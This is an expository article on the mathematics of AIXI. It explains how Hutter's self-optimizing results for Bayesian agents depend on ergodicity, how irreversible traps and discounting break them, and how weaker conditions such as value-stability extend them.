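# Ergodicity, traps and the optimality of AIXI

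## AIXI, its environments and the meaning of ergodicity

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that must act well in a world it does not know beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions when the odds of their outcomes are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a general method for predicting data from an unknown source. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, assigns higher probability to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

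Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The obvious way to test this claim is to compare AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment from the first step. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, had already proved that similar Bayesian agents catch up with the informed agent in some classes of environments. His worked example was the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can always return to a state it has left. Real environments often don't allow this. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts a player who loses an Atari game and starts again with a robot that drives off a cliff and may never get to use what it learned. Once the terms are defined, we can say fairly precisely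 how much of Hutter's guarantee holds in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

### The agent and its environment

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For Leike's robot, the actions are motor commands, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

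The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ records every action and percept before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment $\nu$ maps each history and next action to probabilities over the next percept, written $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. The true environment, the one the agent is in, is $\mu$. This setup assumes that the agent and environment interact only through actions and percepts, which is false for any physical machine.

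Because the rule may depend on the whole history, the framework covers far more than the usual textbook problems. The environment can have parts the agent can't observe, start behaving differently on step 1,000, or react to something the agent did long ago. It can also contain an opponent.

### Value, with and without discounting

The value of a policy is the reward it earns in expectation. Over a lifetime of $m$ steps,

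$$V_\nu^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi[r_1 + \dots + r_m],$$

where the expectation runs over the histories that $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce together. The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ is the highest value that any policy reaches in $\nu$. If the agent knows $\nu$, it can find the optimal policy by working through the tree of possible futures: average over the percepts the environment might return, maximize over the actions the agent might take, and alternate the two in chronological order. This can be hopelessly slow, but there is nothing left to learn.

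An agent's behavior depends heavily on how far it looks ahead. In Hutter's example, an agent plays repeated games of chess and receives a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. If it maximized only the next reward, it would play very badly, but if it looked ahead much further than the length of a typical game, it would play to win.

A fixed lifetime $m$ is awkward when the question is what happens in the long run, since the agent stops at $m$. The alternative is to let time run on forever and give each step a weight $\gamma_t$, with weights that have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The discounted value after a history is then

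$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big].$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without this, every policy's value would shrink to zero over time.

The weights determine how far ahead such an agent effectively looks. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, which is the usual choice in practice, the horizon is constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 459 steps. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. For the same $\varepsilon$, it is about 99,000 steps at step 1,000 and about twice that at step 2,000. An old agent with these weights can run a long experiment with little loss, because the experiment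 takes up a vanishing share of its horizon. Hutter's discounted result for ergodic processes relies on a horizon that grows in this way.

### The Bayes mixture and AIXI

Now suppose that the agent does not know $\mu$, only that it belongs to some finite or countable class $\mathcal{M}$. A Bayesian gives every candidate $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w_\nu$, with weights that sum to 1, and predicts with the weighted average

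$$\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu.$$

This is the Bayes mixture. After history $h$, the weight of $\nu$ becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$, where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in $h$, given the actions in $h$. Candidates that predicted the percepts well gain weight and the others lose it. The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest value when $\xi$ is treated as an environment.

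A small case shows what this costs. There are two doors. In one candidate environment the left door always pays 1 and the right door always pays 0, and in the other candidate the payments are the other way round. Each candidate has weight ½. An informed agent earns $m$ points in $m$ steps. The Bayes-optimal agent has to guess once, after which it knows which candidate is true, so it expects $m - \tfrac12$. This is an instance of a general inequality that Hutter proves,

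$$V_\xi^* \le \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^*,$$

so that uncertainty about the environment can cost reward but never adds any. It follows from a simpler fact: for a fixed policy, the value in the mixture is exactly the weighted average of its values in the candidates. In the door problem the shortfall per step is $1/(2m)$, which goes to zero. A policy whose average reward approaches the informed optimum in this way, for every environment in the class, is self-optimizing.

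AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a particular class and a particular set of weights. The class contains all computable environments. (Strictly it is a little wider, and admits rules whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, so that the mixture itself belongs to the class.) The weights are

$$w_\nu \propto 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a fixed universal computer. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 100-bit program starts out about a million times as probable as one that needs 120 bits. This is the universal prior, a numerical form of Occam's razor, and it depends on the programming language in which one measures length. With a lifetime of $m$ steps, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

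$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_k \dots e_m \mid h_{<k},\,a_k \dots a_m).$$

The formula is the lookahead from the previous section with $\xi$ in place of the known environment.

The assumption that the true environment is in the class looks mild, since Leike notes that current physics gives no sign of being incomputable. But AIXI itself is incomputable, so no program can implement it. Leike showed that it is not even limit computable, which means that no program that keeps revising its answer is sure to eventually settle on AIXI's action. (Policies whose value stays within some $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's are limit computable.) He also reports that neural networks easily outperform the practical approximations of AIXI, and he treats the model as an idealized description of a very capable learner rather than a plan for building one. The optimality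 question makes sense on this reading, because if an agent with unlimited computation fails to match the informed optimum, a lack of computing power is not the cause.

### Ergodic decision processes and traps

A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the last percept and the current action. The percepts are then the states of the process. Most of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, concerns these processes. A mixture of several Markov decision processes is generally not one itself, because the earlier history changes the weights and so affects the next prediction. A Bayesian agent may therefore act differently on two visits to the same state, even when every environment it considers is a Markov decision process.

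Hutter calls a Markov decision process ergodic if there is some policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. For example, suppose three states A, B and C form a ring, and the agent has two actions, *stay* and *move*. Moving leads from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The agent starts in A and earns 1 for each step that ends in C. The process is ergodic because the policy "always move" goes round the ring forever. An informed agent moves twice and then stays in C, earning $m-1$ over $m$ steps. If an ignorant agent wastes the first 100 steps, at worst it is back in A and can still earn $m-101$. It therefore loses at most 100 points, which is negligible per step when $m$ is large.

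The second process has three states, which we call yard, workshop and pit. The agent starts in the yard, where *left* leads to the workshop and *right* leads to the pit. In the workshop, *left* keeps the agent there and *right* returns it to the yard. The pit is an absorbing state, since both actions keep the agent there. Each step that ends in the workshop gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The informed agent goes left from the start and receives a total reward of $m$. An agent that goes right on its first step receives nothing, so its average reward per step is 1 below the optimum for every $m$. No policy visits all three states infinitely often, because the agent cannot leave the pit.

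The pit is a trap, meaning that an agent that falls in can never again earn the reward it could have earned by avoiding it. A pit that gave a reward of 0.3 on every step would still be a trap if the workshop gave 1. If the pit also gave 1, it would not be a trap, but the process would still be non-ergodic. So a process can be free of traps without being ergodic, but a finite ergodic process has no traps in the sense of long-run average reward, since the agent can always get back.

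The word "ergodic" covers several conditions in this literature, and Hutter describes his as the least demanding. Many authors require that *every* policy keeps reaching every state. The ring fails this requirement because an agent that always stays never leaves A. Leike reserves "ergodic" for the strict condition and calls a process "weakly communicating" if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in finite expected time. For finitely many states this amounts to Hutter's condition, which reinforcement learning theory more commonly calls "communicating". A theorem that assumes only the weak condition is stronger. Under the strict condition an agent reaches every state whatever it does, which removes much of the problem of exploration. Hutter's condition guarantees only that a way back exists, so the agent still has to find it.

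None of these conditions carries over directly to the class AIXI works with. Any environment can be treated as Markov by taking the complete history as the state, but then, as Hutter observes, each state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, so a definition that relies on revisiting states can't be usefully applied. The notion of a trap does carry over, because it compares rewards and doesn't require states. An environment that gives half as much reward forever after the agent has pressed a certain button on step 7 contains a trap, even if every later observation looks the same as before. AIXI's class contains the ring, the yard with its pit, and endless variations on both.

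### The other meaning of ergodic

A second sense of "ergodicity", from statistical physics and economics, has also become common in reinforcement learning. The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, March 2026) applies it to the rewards that a fixed policy produces. The ensemble average is the mean reward at one step over very many independent runs. The time average is the mean reward over all the steps of one run. The reward process is ergodic in this second sense if the two averages agree.

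Their main example is a bet in which a player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent and tails takes away 40 per cent. After two tosses the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The mean is 110.25, in line with expected growth of 5 per cent a round, but three of the four results are losses. One win and one loss multiply the stake by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds the expected fortune is about 13,150 and the typical fortune about 0.52. The expected fortune is so high because a tiny group of players gets extremely lucky. A player who stakes only a quarter of the money each time gives up most of the expected growth but typically gains about 0.6 per cent a round.

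This is a real objection to an agent that maximizes expected value, and more learning does not remove it, because someone who knows the odds perfectly and maximizes expected wealth will stake everything and almost surely go broke. The dispute is about the goal, and AIXI takes the goal of maximizing expected reward as given. Its reward on each step is between 0 and 1, so a fortune that grows without limit cannot itself be the reward.

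The two senses are closest when something irreversible can happen. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip in expectation and the safe route 80, but a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed, which is a trap in the sense defined above. An agent that knows these numbers and maximizes expected total reward does not need a new objective to avoid this trap. Even over infinitely many trips, the direct route yields only 8,910 points in expectation, and the safe route overtakes it after roughly 1,900 time steps. A long enough horizon therefore solves the robot's problem, whereas no horizon makes the expected-wealth maximizer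 in the coin game stake less.

Hutter defines ergodicity as a property of an environment that concerns what some policy *could* reach, while the tutorial defines it as a property of the rewards under one policy. Neither property implies the other. In the ring, "always move" keeps returning to every state, but the average reward across runs is 1 on step 2, while the average along each run is ⅓. In the yard, the policy that heads straight for the pit earns 0 on every step of every run, so its two averages agree even though the agent can never leave the pit.

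## How Hutter's proof works and where it needs ergodicity

Hutter's proof has two parts. The first shows that if some policy does well in every environment of a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does too. This part doesn't require the environments to be ergodic or to meet any other condition. The second part constructs a crude policy that acts at random for a while and then exploits what it has seen. This policy does well in ergodic Markov decision processes, but the argument fails when environments have traps.

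### From any good policy to the Bayes policy

Fix a lifetime of $m$ steps. Let $\pi_\xi$ be the Bayes-optimal policy, let $\tilde\pi$ be any other policy, and write

$$\Delta_\nu = V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}$$

for the reward that $\tilde\pi$ loses in $\nu$ compared with a policy that knows $\nu$. Hutter's first lemma limits what $\pi_\xi$ can lose in the true environment $\mu$:

$$0 \;\le\; V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\Delta_\nu .$$

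To derive it, start with the loss of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$, multiplied by the prior weight $w_\mu$. This is one term of a sum over the whole class. No policy beats the informed optimum, so the other terms are at least zero, and

$$w_\mu\big(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\big).$$

Value is linear in the environment (the weighted average from the previous section), and $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value in the mixture, so

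$$\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi_\xi} = V_\xi^{\pi_\xi} \;\ge\; V_\xi^{\tilde\pi} = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}.$$

Replacing $\pi_\xi$ by $\tilde\pi$ on the right-hand side of the earlier inequality can therefore only make that side larger. It becomes $\sum_\nu w_\nu\Delta_\nu$, and dividing by $w_\mu$ gives the lemma. (The same linearity makes the Bayes policy Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one.)

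In the two-door example from the previous section, let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that tries the left door first and then stays with whichever door gives reward. It loses nothing in one candidate and 1 point in the other, so its weighted loss is ½. By the lemma, the Bayes policy loses at most ½ ÷ ½ = 1 point in either candidate. It loses 1 point when it guesses wrong, so the bound is exact here.

The factor $1/w_\mu$ is usually much larger than this. If $\mu$ has prior weight $2^{-100}$, the factor is about $10^{30}$. A constant factor does not affect a limit, however large it is, but the bound can be vacuous for any lifetime we might care about in practice.

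Next, suppose that for each lifetime $m$ there is a policy $\tilde\pi_m$, and that its loss per step goes to zero in every environment of the class as $m$ grows. Hutter shows that the weighted average of these losses then goes to zero. This is obvious for a finite class. For an infinite one, we can list the environments and cut the list so that those after the cut have a total weight below $\varepsilon$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so these environments add at most $\varepsilon$ to the average loss per step, however badly $\tilde\pi_m$ does in them. Only finitely many environments come before the cut, so once $m is large enough, the loss per step is below $\varepsilon$ in all of them. The average is then below $2\varepsilon$. It therefore goes to zero as $m$ grows, and still does after we divide it by the constant $w_\mu$.

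So if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes policy is too (Hutter's Theorem 4). The converse is immediate, because the Bayes policy is itself a policy. If a single function $\Delta(m)$ bounds the total loss of $\tilde\pi_m$ in every environment, the Bayes policy loses at most $\Delta(m)/w_\mu$ in environment $\mu$, so the same convergence rate holds up to the factor $1/w_\mu$. Without a common bound, environments further down the list may need longer and longer lifetimes, and the theorem gives no rate.

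In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) defends results of this relative form by arguing that we shouldn't blame the Bayes agent for failing at a task no policy can solve. That seems fair, but it also means we can't use the theorem to judge how well the agent does in a class until somebody has found a good policy for that class, and Hutter had already acknowledged in the 2002 paper that some classes have none.

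### From a fixed lifetime to discounted rewards

Theorem 4 concerns a sequence of agents, not a single agent that improves over time. The agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps and the agent with a lifetime of 1,000,000 steps follow different policies, and the theorem compares their averages over whole lifetimes.

Letting the lifetime go to infinity does not fix this. In his survey of AIXI, Hutter describes a worker who can take $l$ days of paid holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of unpaid work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With a longer lifetime, the best plan begins with a longer stretch of work. In the limit, the worker, who knows the rules perfectly, never stops working and never gets paid.

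Hutter therefore switches to discounted rewards and asks how the agent does from step $t$ on, given the history $h_{<t}$. The lemma carries over with every quantity evaluated at that history:

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}(h_{<t}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\mu(h_{<t})}\sum_\nu w_\nu(h_{<t})\,\Delta_\nu(h_{<t}),$$

where $w_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the posterior weight of $\nu$, its weight after the agent has taken the history into account. Here $\Delta_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the loss, from this history on, of a comparison policy $\tilde\pi_t$, which may be a different one at each step.

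The prior weight $w_\mu$ was constant, but the posterior weight changes with every percept. If the weight of the true environment approached zero, the right-hand side could stay large even as all the losses $\Delta_\nu$ vanished.

To rule this out, Hutter looks at the ratio

$$z_t = \frac{w_\mu}{w_\mu(h_{<t})} = \frac{\xi(h_{<t})}{\mu(h_{<t})},$$

which measures how much better the mixture has predicted the percepts so far than the truth has. The next percept $e$ comes from $\mu$, so the expected value of the next ratio is

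$$\mathbb{E}[z_{t+1}\mid h_{<t}a_t] = \sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)\;z_t\,\frac{\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)} \;\le\; z_t .$$

The sum runs over the percepts that are possible under $\mu$. The factors of $\mu$ cancel, and the remaining probabilities under $\xi$ add up to at most 1. The ratio of $\xi$'s probability to $\mu$'s is therefore not expected to increase under $\mu$.

For example, suppose the true environment tosses a fair coin, and the only other candidate tosses a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each has weight ½, so the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.55. After heads, $z$ is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and after tails it is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The average is 1, which is where $z$ started.

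Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises in expectation a supermartingale. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that cannot go below zero converges to a finite value with probability 1. So $z_t$ stays finite, and the posterior weight of the truth stays above some positive number. A standard inequality for such processes also implies that the chance of the true environment ever losing 99 per cent of its initial weight is at most 1 per cent.

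This leads to Theorem 7. If the losses of the comparison policies $\tilde\pi_t$ go to zero in every environment of the class, then the loss of the Bayes policy in the true environment goes to zero with probability 1.

The environment generates the percepts in a history, but the theorem leaves the past actions open. It guarantees its conclusion for a given sequence of actions only if its premise, that the losses vanish, holds for the same sequence. We want the conclusion for the actions the Bayes agent itself takes. These come from an enormous lookahead and are hard to characterize, so Hutter says that one usually has to prove the premise for all action sequences.

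Leike reports that this theorem has caused great confusion because the version in Hutter's 2005 book is not very explicit about how the histories arise. In his own version, Leike names the policy that produces them. If that policy explores thoroughly and the comparison policies do well on the resulting history, a Bayes agent that takes over from this history does well too. But a Bayes agent that has to gather its own data may explore too little, and then the theorem doesn't apply to it.

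### Explore at random, then exploit

Hutter still has to find a good policy for ergodic Markov decision processes, and in Theorem 8 he uses a very simple one. For the first $k$ steps, the policy picks actions uniformly at random. It counts how often each action led from each state to each possible next state, and uses these frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities. For the remaining $m-k$ steps, it follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. It doesn't need to estimate rewards separately, because each state includes its reward.

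The errors in the estimates shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$, so that four times as many random steps halve them. Hutter states, without working out the details, that similar processes have similar optimal policies and similar values. The average reward lost through imperfect estimates is then also of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. The random phase itself costs at most $k$ points, a share $k/m$ of the highest possible total. A longer random phase raises the second cost and lowers the first. They balance when

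$$\frac{k}{m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k = m^{2/3},$$

and both are then equal to $m^{-1/3}$. For a lifetime of $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ steps, leaving constants aside, the trade-off looks like this:

| Random steps $k$ | Largest cost of exploring | Order of the loss from errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 250,000 | 25% | 0.2% |

With 10,000 random steps, the agent ends up within about 2 per cent of the informed optimum. With a lifetime of a billion steps, the two losses balance at a million random steps, and each falls to 0.1 per cent. The loss per step therefore goes to zero as the lifetime grows, although the total number of points lost keeps growing.

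### The step that uses ergodicity

The counts are useful only if random behavior keeps reaching every state, and this is the line of the proof that relies on ergodicity. Let the process have $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let $T_{\min}$ be the smallest transition probability that is not zero. Since some policy visits every state infinitely often, there is a path from any state to any other that takes at most $S-1$ steps. At each step of the path, a random agent picks the right action with probability $1/A$, and the environment then makes the right transition with probability at least $T_{\min}$. So from wherever it is, the agent reaches any given state within $S-1$ steps with probability at least

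$$\left(\frac{T_{\min}}{A}\right)^{S-1} > 0 .$$

The expected number of times the agent sees each possible transition during the random phase is therefore at least $\frac{k}{S}(T_{\min}/A)^S$, which grows in proportion to $k$.

The ring from the previous section has three states, two actions and no randomness. The agent gets from A to C in two steps with probability ¼, and the formula gives an expected count of at least 417 for each transition over 10,000 random steps. The true figure is about 1,667, because the agent spends a third of its time in each state. The lower bound shrinks quickly for larger processes. With ten states, four actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, it takes about $10^{17}$ random steps before the bound reaches one expected occurrence of every transition. Hutter did not try to optimize this policy, and a better explorer would need far fewer steps, but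 the constants ignored by the phrase "constants aside" can be very large.

The same policy can also be run in the yard with the pit, where the probability of getting from the pit to the workshop is zero. Each time the random agent stands in the yard, it has an even chance of choosing the pit, and on average it collects 2 points before it falls in. It then spends the rest of its 10,000 random steps learning about the pit and the next 990,000 steps exploiting what it has learned. It earns nothing after falling in, while the informed agent earns 1,000,000 points.

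Ergodicity is needed for a second reason, which Hutter's outline leaves implicit. After the random phase, he compares the agent with an optimal policy that continues *from the same history*. A result about the whole lifetime also requires this continuation to be about as good as what the agent could get if it had acted optimally from the start. In the ring it is, since the agent is never more than two moves from C. In the pit, the best possible continuation is worth nothing, so the agent matches it perfectly. Accurate estimates would not help, since the agent may know exactly where the workshop is and still have no way to get there.

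The good policy that Theorem 4 requires can exist even when the environments contain traps. For example, a class could contain the yard and a second version in which the workshop gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. Neither process is ergodic, but "go left and stay there" is optimal in both, so the Bayes policy is self-optimizing for this class. The premise fails when the fatal action differs between candidates. If we add a mirror image of the yard, in which *left* leads to the pit, every possible first action is fatal in one of the candidates.

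### Why the horizon has to grow

For discounted rewards, Hutter needs a comparison policy at every step $t$ that works after any history. He uses a policy $\tilde\pi_t$ that ignores the history. It takes $n$ random steps starting at step $t$, estimates the transition probabilities from those steps alone, and then exploits the estimates. In an ergodic process the agent can do this from any state, so the premise of Theorem 7 holds for all action sequences, including those of the Bayes agent. An agent that switched to the new comparison policy at every step would keep restarting its exploration and never exploit its estimates. But the proof only requires the comparison policies to exist, and the Bayes policy, which is a single consistent policy, matches their performance.

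The random phase must get longer as $t$ grows, so that the estimates improve, and yet take up a vanishing share of the remaining discount weight. That share is

$$\frac{\Gamma_t - \Gamma_{t+n}}{\Gamma_t}.$$

With weights $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ is about $1/t$, and a random phase of $n$ steps starting at step $t$ uses up about $n/(t+n)$ of it. At step 1,000,000, a phase of 10,000 steps uses up about 1 per cent, as in the undiscounted example. With geometric weights and $\gamma = 0.99$, even 100 random steps use up 63 per cent, regardless of when they start. Hutter's condition is that $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ approaches 1, so that neighboring steps eventually count almost equally. The weights $1/t^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric weights do not, because their ratio is always $\gamma$, which is less than 1.

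Geometric discounting can fail even without a wasteful comparison policy, as a small example shows. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives 1 in one candidate environment, which has weight 0.01, and always gives 0 in the other, which has weight 0.99. One pull of B reveals which environment the agent is in, and the agent can go back to A at any time, so there are no traps. Suppose the true environment is the one where B gives 1.

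If the agent pulls B for the first time at step $t$, its expected gain from finding a better lever is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times \Gamma_t$, and its expected loss from wasting a step is $0.99 \times 0.5 \times \gamma_t$. Pulling B is better than never pulling it only if $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$ is greater than 99. With geometric weights this ratio is $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every step. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 10, so the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls B, and if B is the better lever, it earns half of what it could. For any other $\gamma$ below 1, the agent also never pulls B if its prior weight on B being the better lever is small enough.

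With weights $1/t^2$, the ratio $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$ is roughly $t$ and passes 99 at around step 99. The agent waits until about step 200, because a wasted step loses less reward the later it comes, and then it pulls B and learns the truth. Leike confirms the general point that if the effective horizon stays bounded, the wrong prior can stop a Bayes agent from ever becoming optimal in ergodic processes with finitely many states.

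The discounted criterion compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's own history, so an agent at the bottom of the pit meets it trivially. Traps can still break the premise if it must hold for all action sequences. Suppose the yard and its mirror image also have an action *wait*. After a million steps of waiting, the agent has learned nothing. A value close to 1 is still achievable in each environment, but no single policy can come close to that in both.

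### What the result covers

Combining the two parts gives Hutter's Corollary 1. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, and let $\xi$ be a mixture that gives each of them a positive weight. Then in every environment in $\mathcal{M}$, the average reward of the Bayes-optimal policy for lifetime $m$ approaches the informed optimum as $m$ grows. The discounted value of the Bayes-optimal policy also approaches the optimum as $t$ grows, provided that $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ approaches 1. For a finite class, the gap in average reward shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$, up to a constant. (If the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, that constant is so large that the bound means nothing before about $10^{90}$ steps.)

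The restriction to countable classes matters little in practice, because the ergodic processes with rational transition probabilities form a countable class and come arbitrarily close to any other ergodic process. Hutter also expects the corollary to hold for continuous families under mild conditions. He describes his agent as the first purely Bayesian agent with an unbounded horizon that is self-optimizing for ergodic processes.

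The corollary applies only to an agent whose mixture contains nothing but ergodic processes. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so the corollary doesn't apply to AIXI, even when its true environment is ergodic. This is because the sum in the lemma runs over every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the ring is the true environment and has weight ½, while the yard and its mirror image have weight 0.005 each. (The ring's two actions double as *left* and *right*.) Whatever a policy does first, its losses in the yard and the mirror image add up to at least 1 point per step, so its weighted loss is at least 0.005 per step. The lemma's bound on the Bayes agent's loss in the ring is therefore at least 0.005/½ = 0.01 points per step, however long the agent lives. If the ring had weight one in a million, the bound would be at least 5,000 points per step, although no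 agent can lose more than 1.

So Hutter's argument gives us no reason to expect AIXI to do well in the ring, though this does not prove that it does badly. To get the guarantee, we would have to exclude from the mixture every pair of environments like the yard and its mirror image, and then the agent would no longer be universal.

In *Open Problems*, Hutter says that he showed "a variant of AIXI" to be self-optimizing. Later papers sometimes omit the qualification "a variant of". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI itself as self-optimizing, on the grounds that it is a universal Bayesian agent. The Bayes policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if any policy is, and this result applies to AIXI, but no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also reports, in the same passage,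 that AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behavior under a bad choice of universal prior.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes AIXI as able, in principle, to optimally maximize reward in any computable environment, and as self-optimizing "in many environments". The first claim is right only if "optimally" refers to expected reward under AIXI's own mixture. The second applies self-optimization to individual environments, but the property is defined for a policy over a whole class of environments. If the class has only one member, self-optimization is trivial because the optimal policy for that environment has it.

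### Weaker conditions than ergodicity

Ergodicity is only one way to satisfy the premise of the general theorem. Bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown chances of paying out, are a simple special case of ergodic processes, as are classification tasks and environments whose percepts are independent draws from one distribution. Hutter also lists classes that are not Markov decision processes but still admit self-optimizing policies, though he leaves the proofs for elsewhere. They include repeated games, prediction problems, processes that depend on the last several percepts, and some processes with hidden states. Repeated games belong on the list because a player who blunders in one game of chess starts the next from a fresh board. In a prediction problem, a wrong guess doesn't affect the sequence that the agent is trying to predict.

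These examples suggest that the agent needs to get back to a high level of reward, but not to any particular state. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) formalized this idea in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. Suppose two agents are in the same environment. The first has taken $t$ actions, possibly all of them bad, and then finds out what the environment is. The second has acted optimally from the beginning. The environment is *value-stable* if the first agent can keep up with the second's rewards from then on, except for a one-off loss that is a vanishing fraction of $t$. A loss of 1,000 points after a million bad steps would fit this pattern, but a loss that was always half the number of bad steps would not.

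In symbols, let $R^*_{t,n}$ be the reward that the second agent collects from step $t$ to step $t+n$, which the definition represents by a fixed sequence of numbers whose average approaches the optimum. Let $R^\pi_{t,n}$ be the reward of the first agent over the same steps. For every history $h_{<t}$ there must be a policy $\pi$ such that

$$P\big(R^*_{t,n} - R^\pi_{t,n} > d(t,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \,\big|\, h_{<t}\big) \;\le\; \varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

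The catching-up loss $d(t,\varepsilon)$ must grow more slowly than $t$. The probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ must have a finite sum over $n$ and must not depend on the history. The condition does not involve states, so it makes sense for environments in which no complete history ever repeats.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that a self-optimizing policy exists for any countable class of value-stable environments. Their policy is easiest to explain for deterministic environments. The agent exploits the first candidate environment on its list that fits the history. From time to time, it picks a candidate in which it could earn a higher reward and acts as if that candidate were true. If it doesn't get that reward, it crosses the candidate off. If it does, it returns to its first candidate and tests both again more strictly, until one of them turns out to be wrong. The agent can keep testing forever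 without lowering its average reward, because the reward it loses in catching up after a test is small compared with its age.

Every ergodic process with finitely many states is value-stable, because the agent can travel to a state that the optimal policy visits and act optimally from there. Some environments with infinitely many states are also value-stable. In one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, the agent moves along an endless row of levers and can return to the first one in a single step, however far it has gone.

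If instead the agent can move back only one lever at a time, and only the first lever gives reward, then after $n$ steps in the wrong direction it needs $n$ steps to return. The environment has no traps, and Ryabko and Hutter call it recoverable, but it isn't value-stable.

Slow recovery like this can be enough to make learning impossible. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a class of environments that have two actions, *a* and *b*. In the basic environment, *a* always gives a reward of 1 and *b* always gives 0. In each of the others, *b* starts to give 2 once the agent has taken *a* some minimum number of times and then taken *b* more times in a row than it has ever taken *a*. An agent that has taken *a* 1,000 times must therefore take *b* 1,001 times in a row to find out whether there is a bonus. If nothing happens, the minimum may be higher, so the agent has to take *a* more often and try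 again with an even longer run of *b*'s. If it keeps testing, its average reward in the basic environment falls below ½ again and again, when it could have been 1, and if it stops, it misses the bonus in some other environment. So no policy is self-optimizing for this class, although the agent can get back to the best average reward from any history.

So the absence of traps is not sufficient, and the agent must also be able to recover quickly. Value-stability, however, is not necessary. If we remove the basic environment from this class, the agent knows that a bonus exists and can keep looking until it finds it. A self-optimizing policy then exists, even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable.

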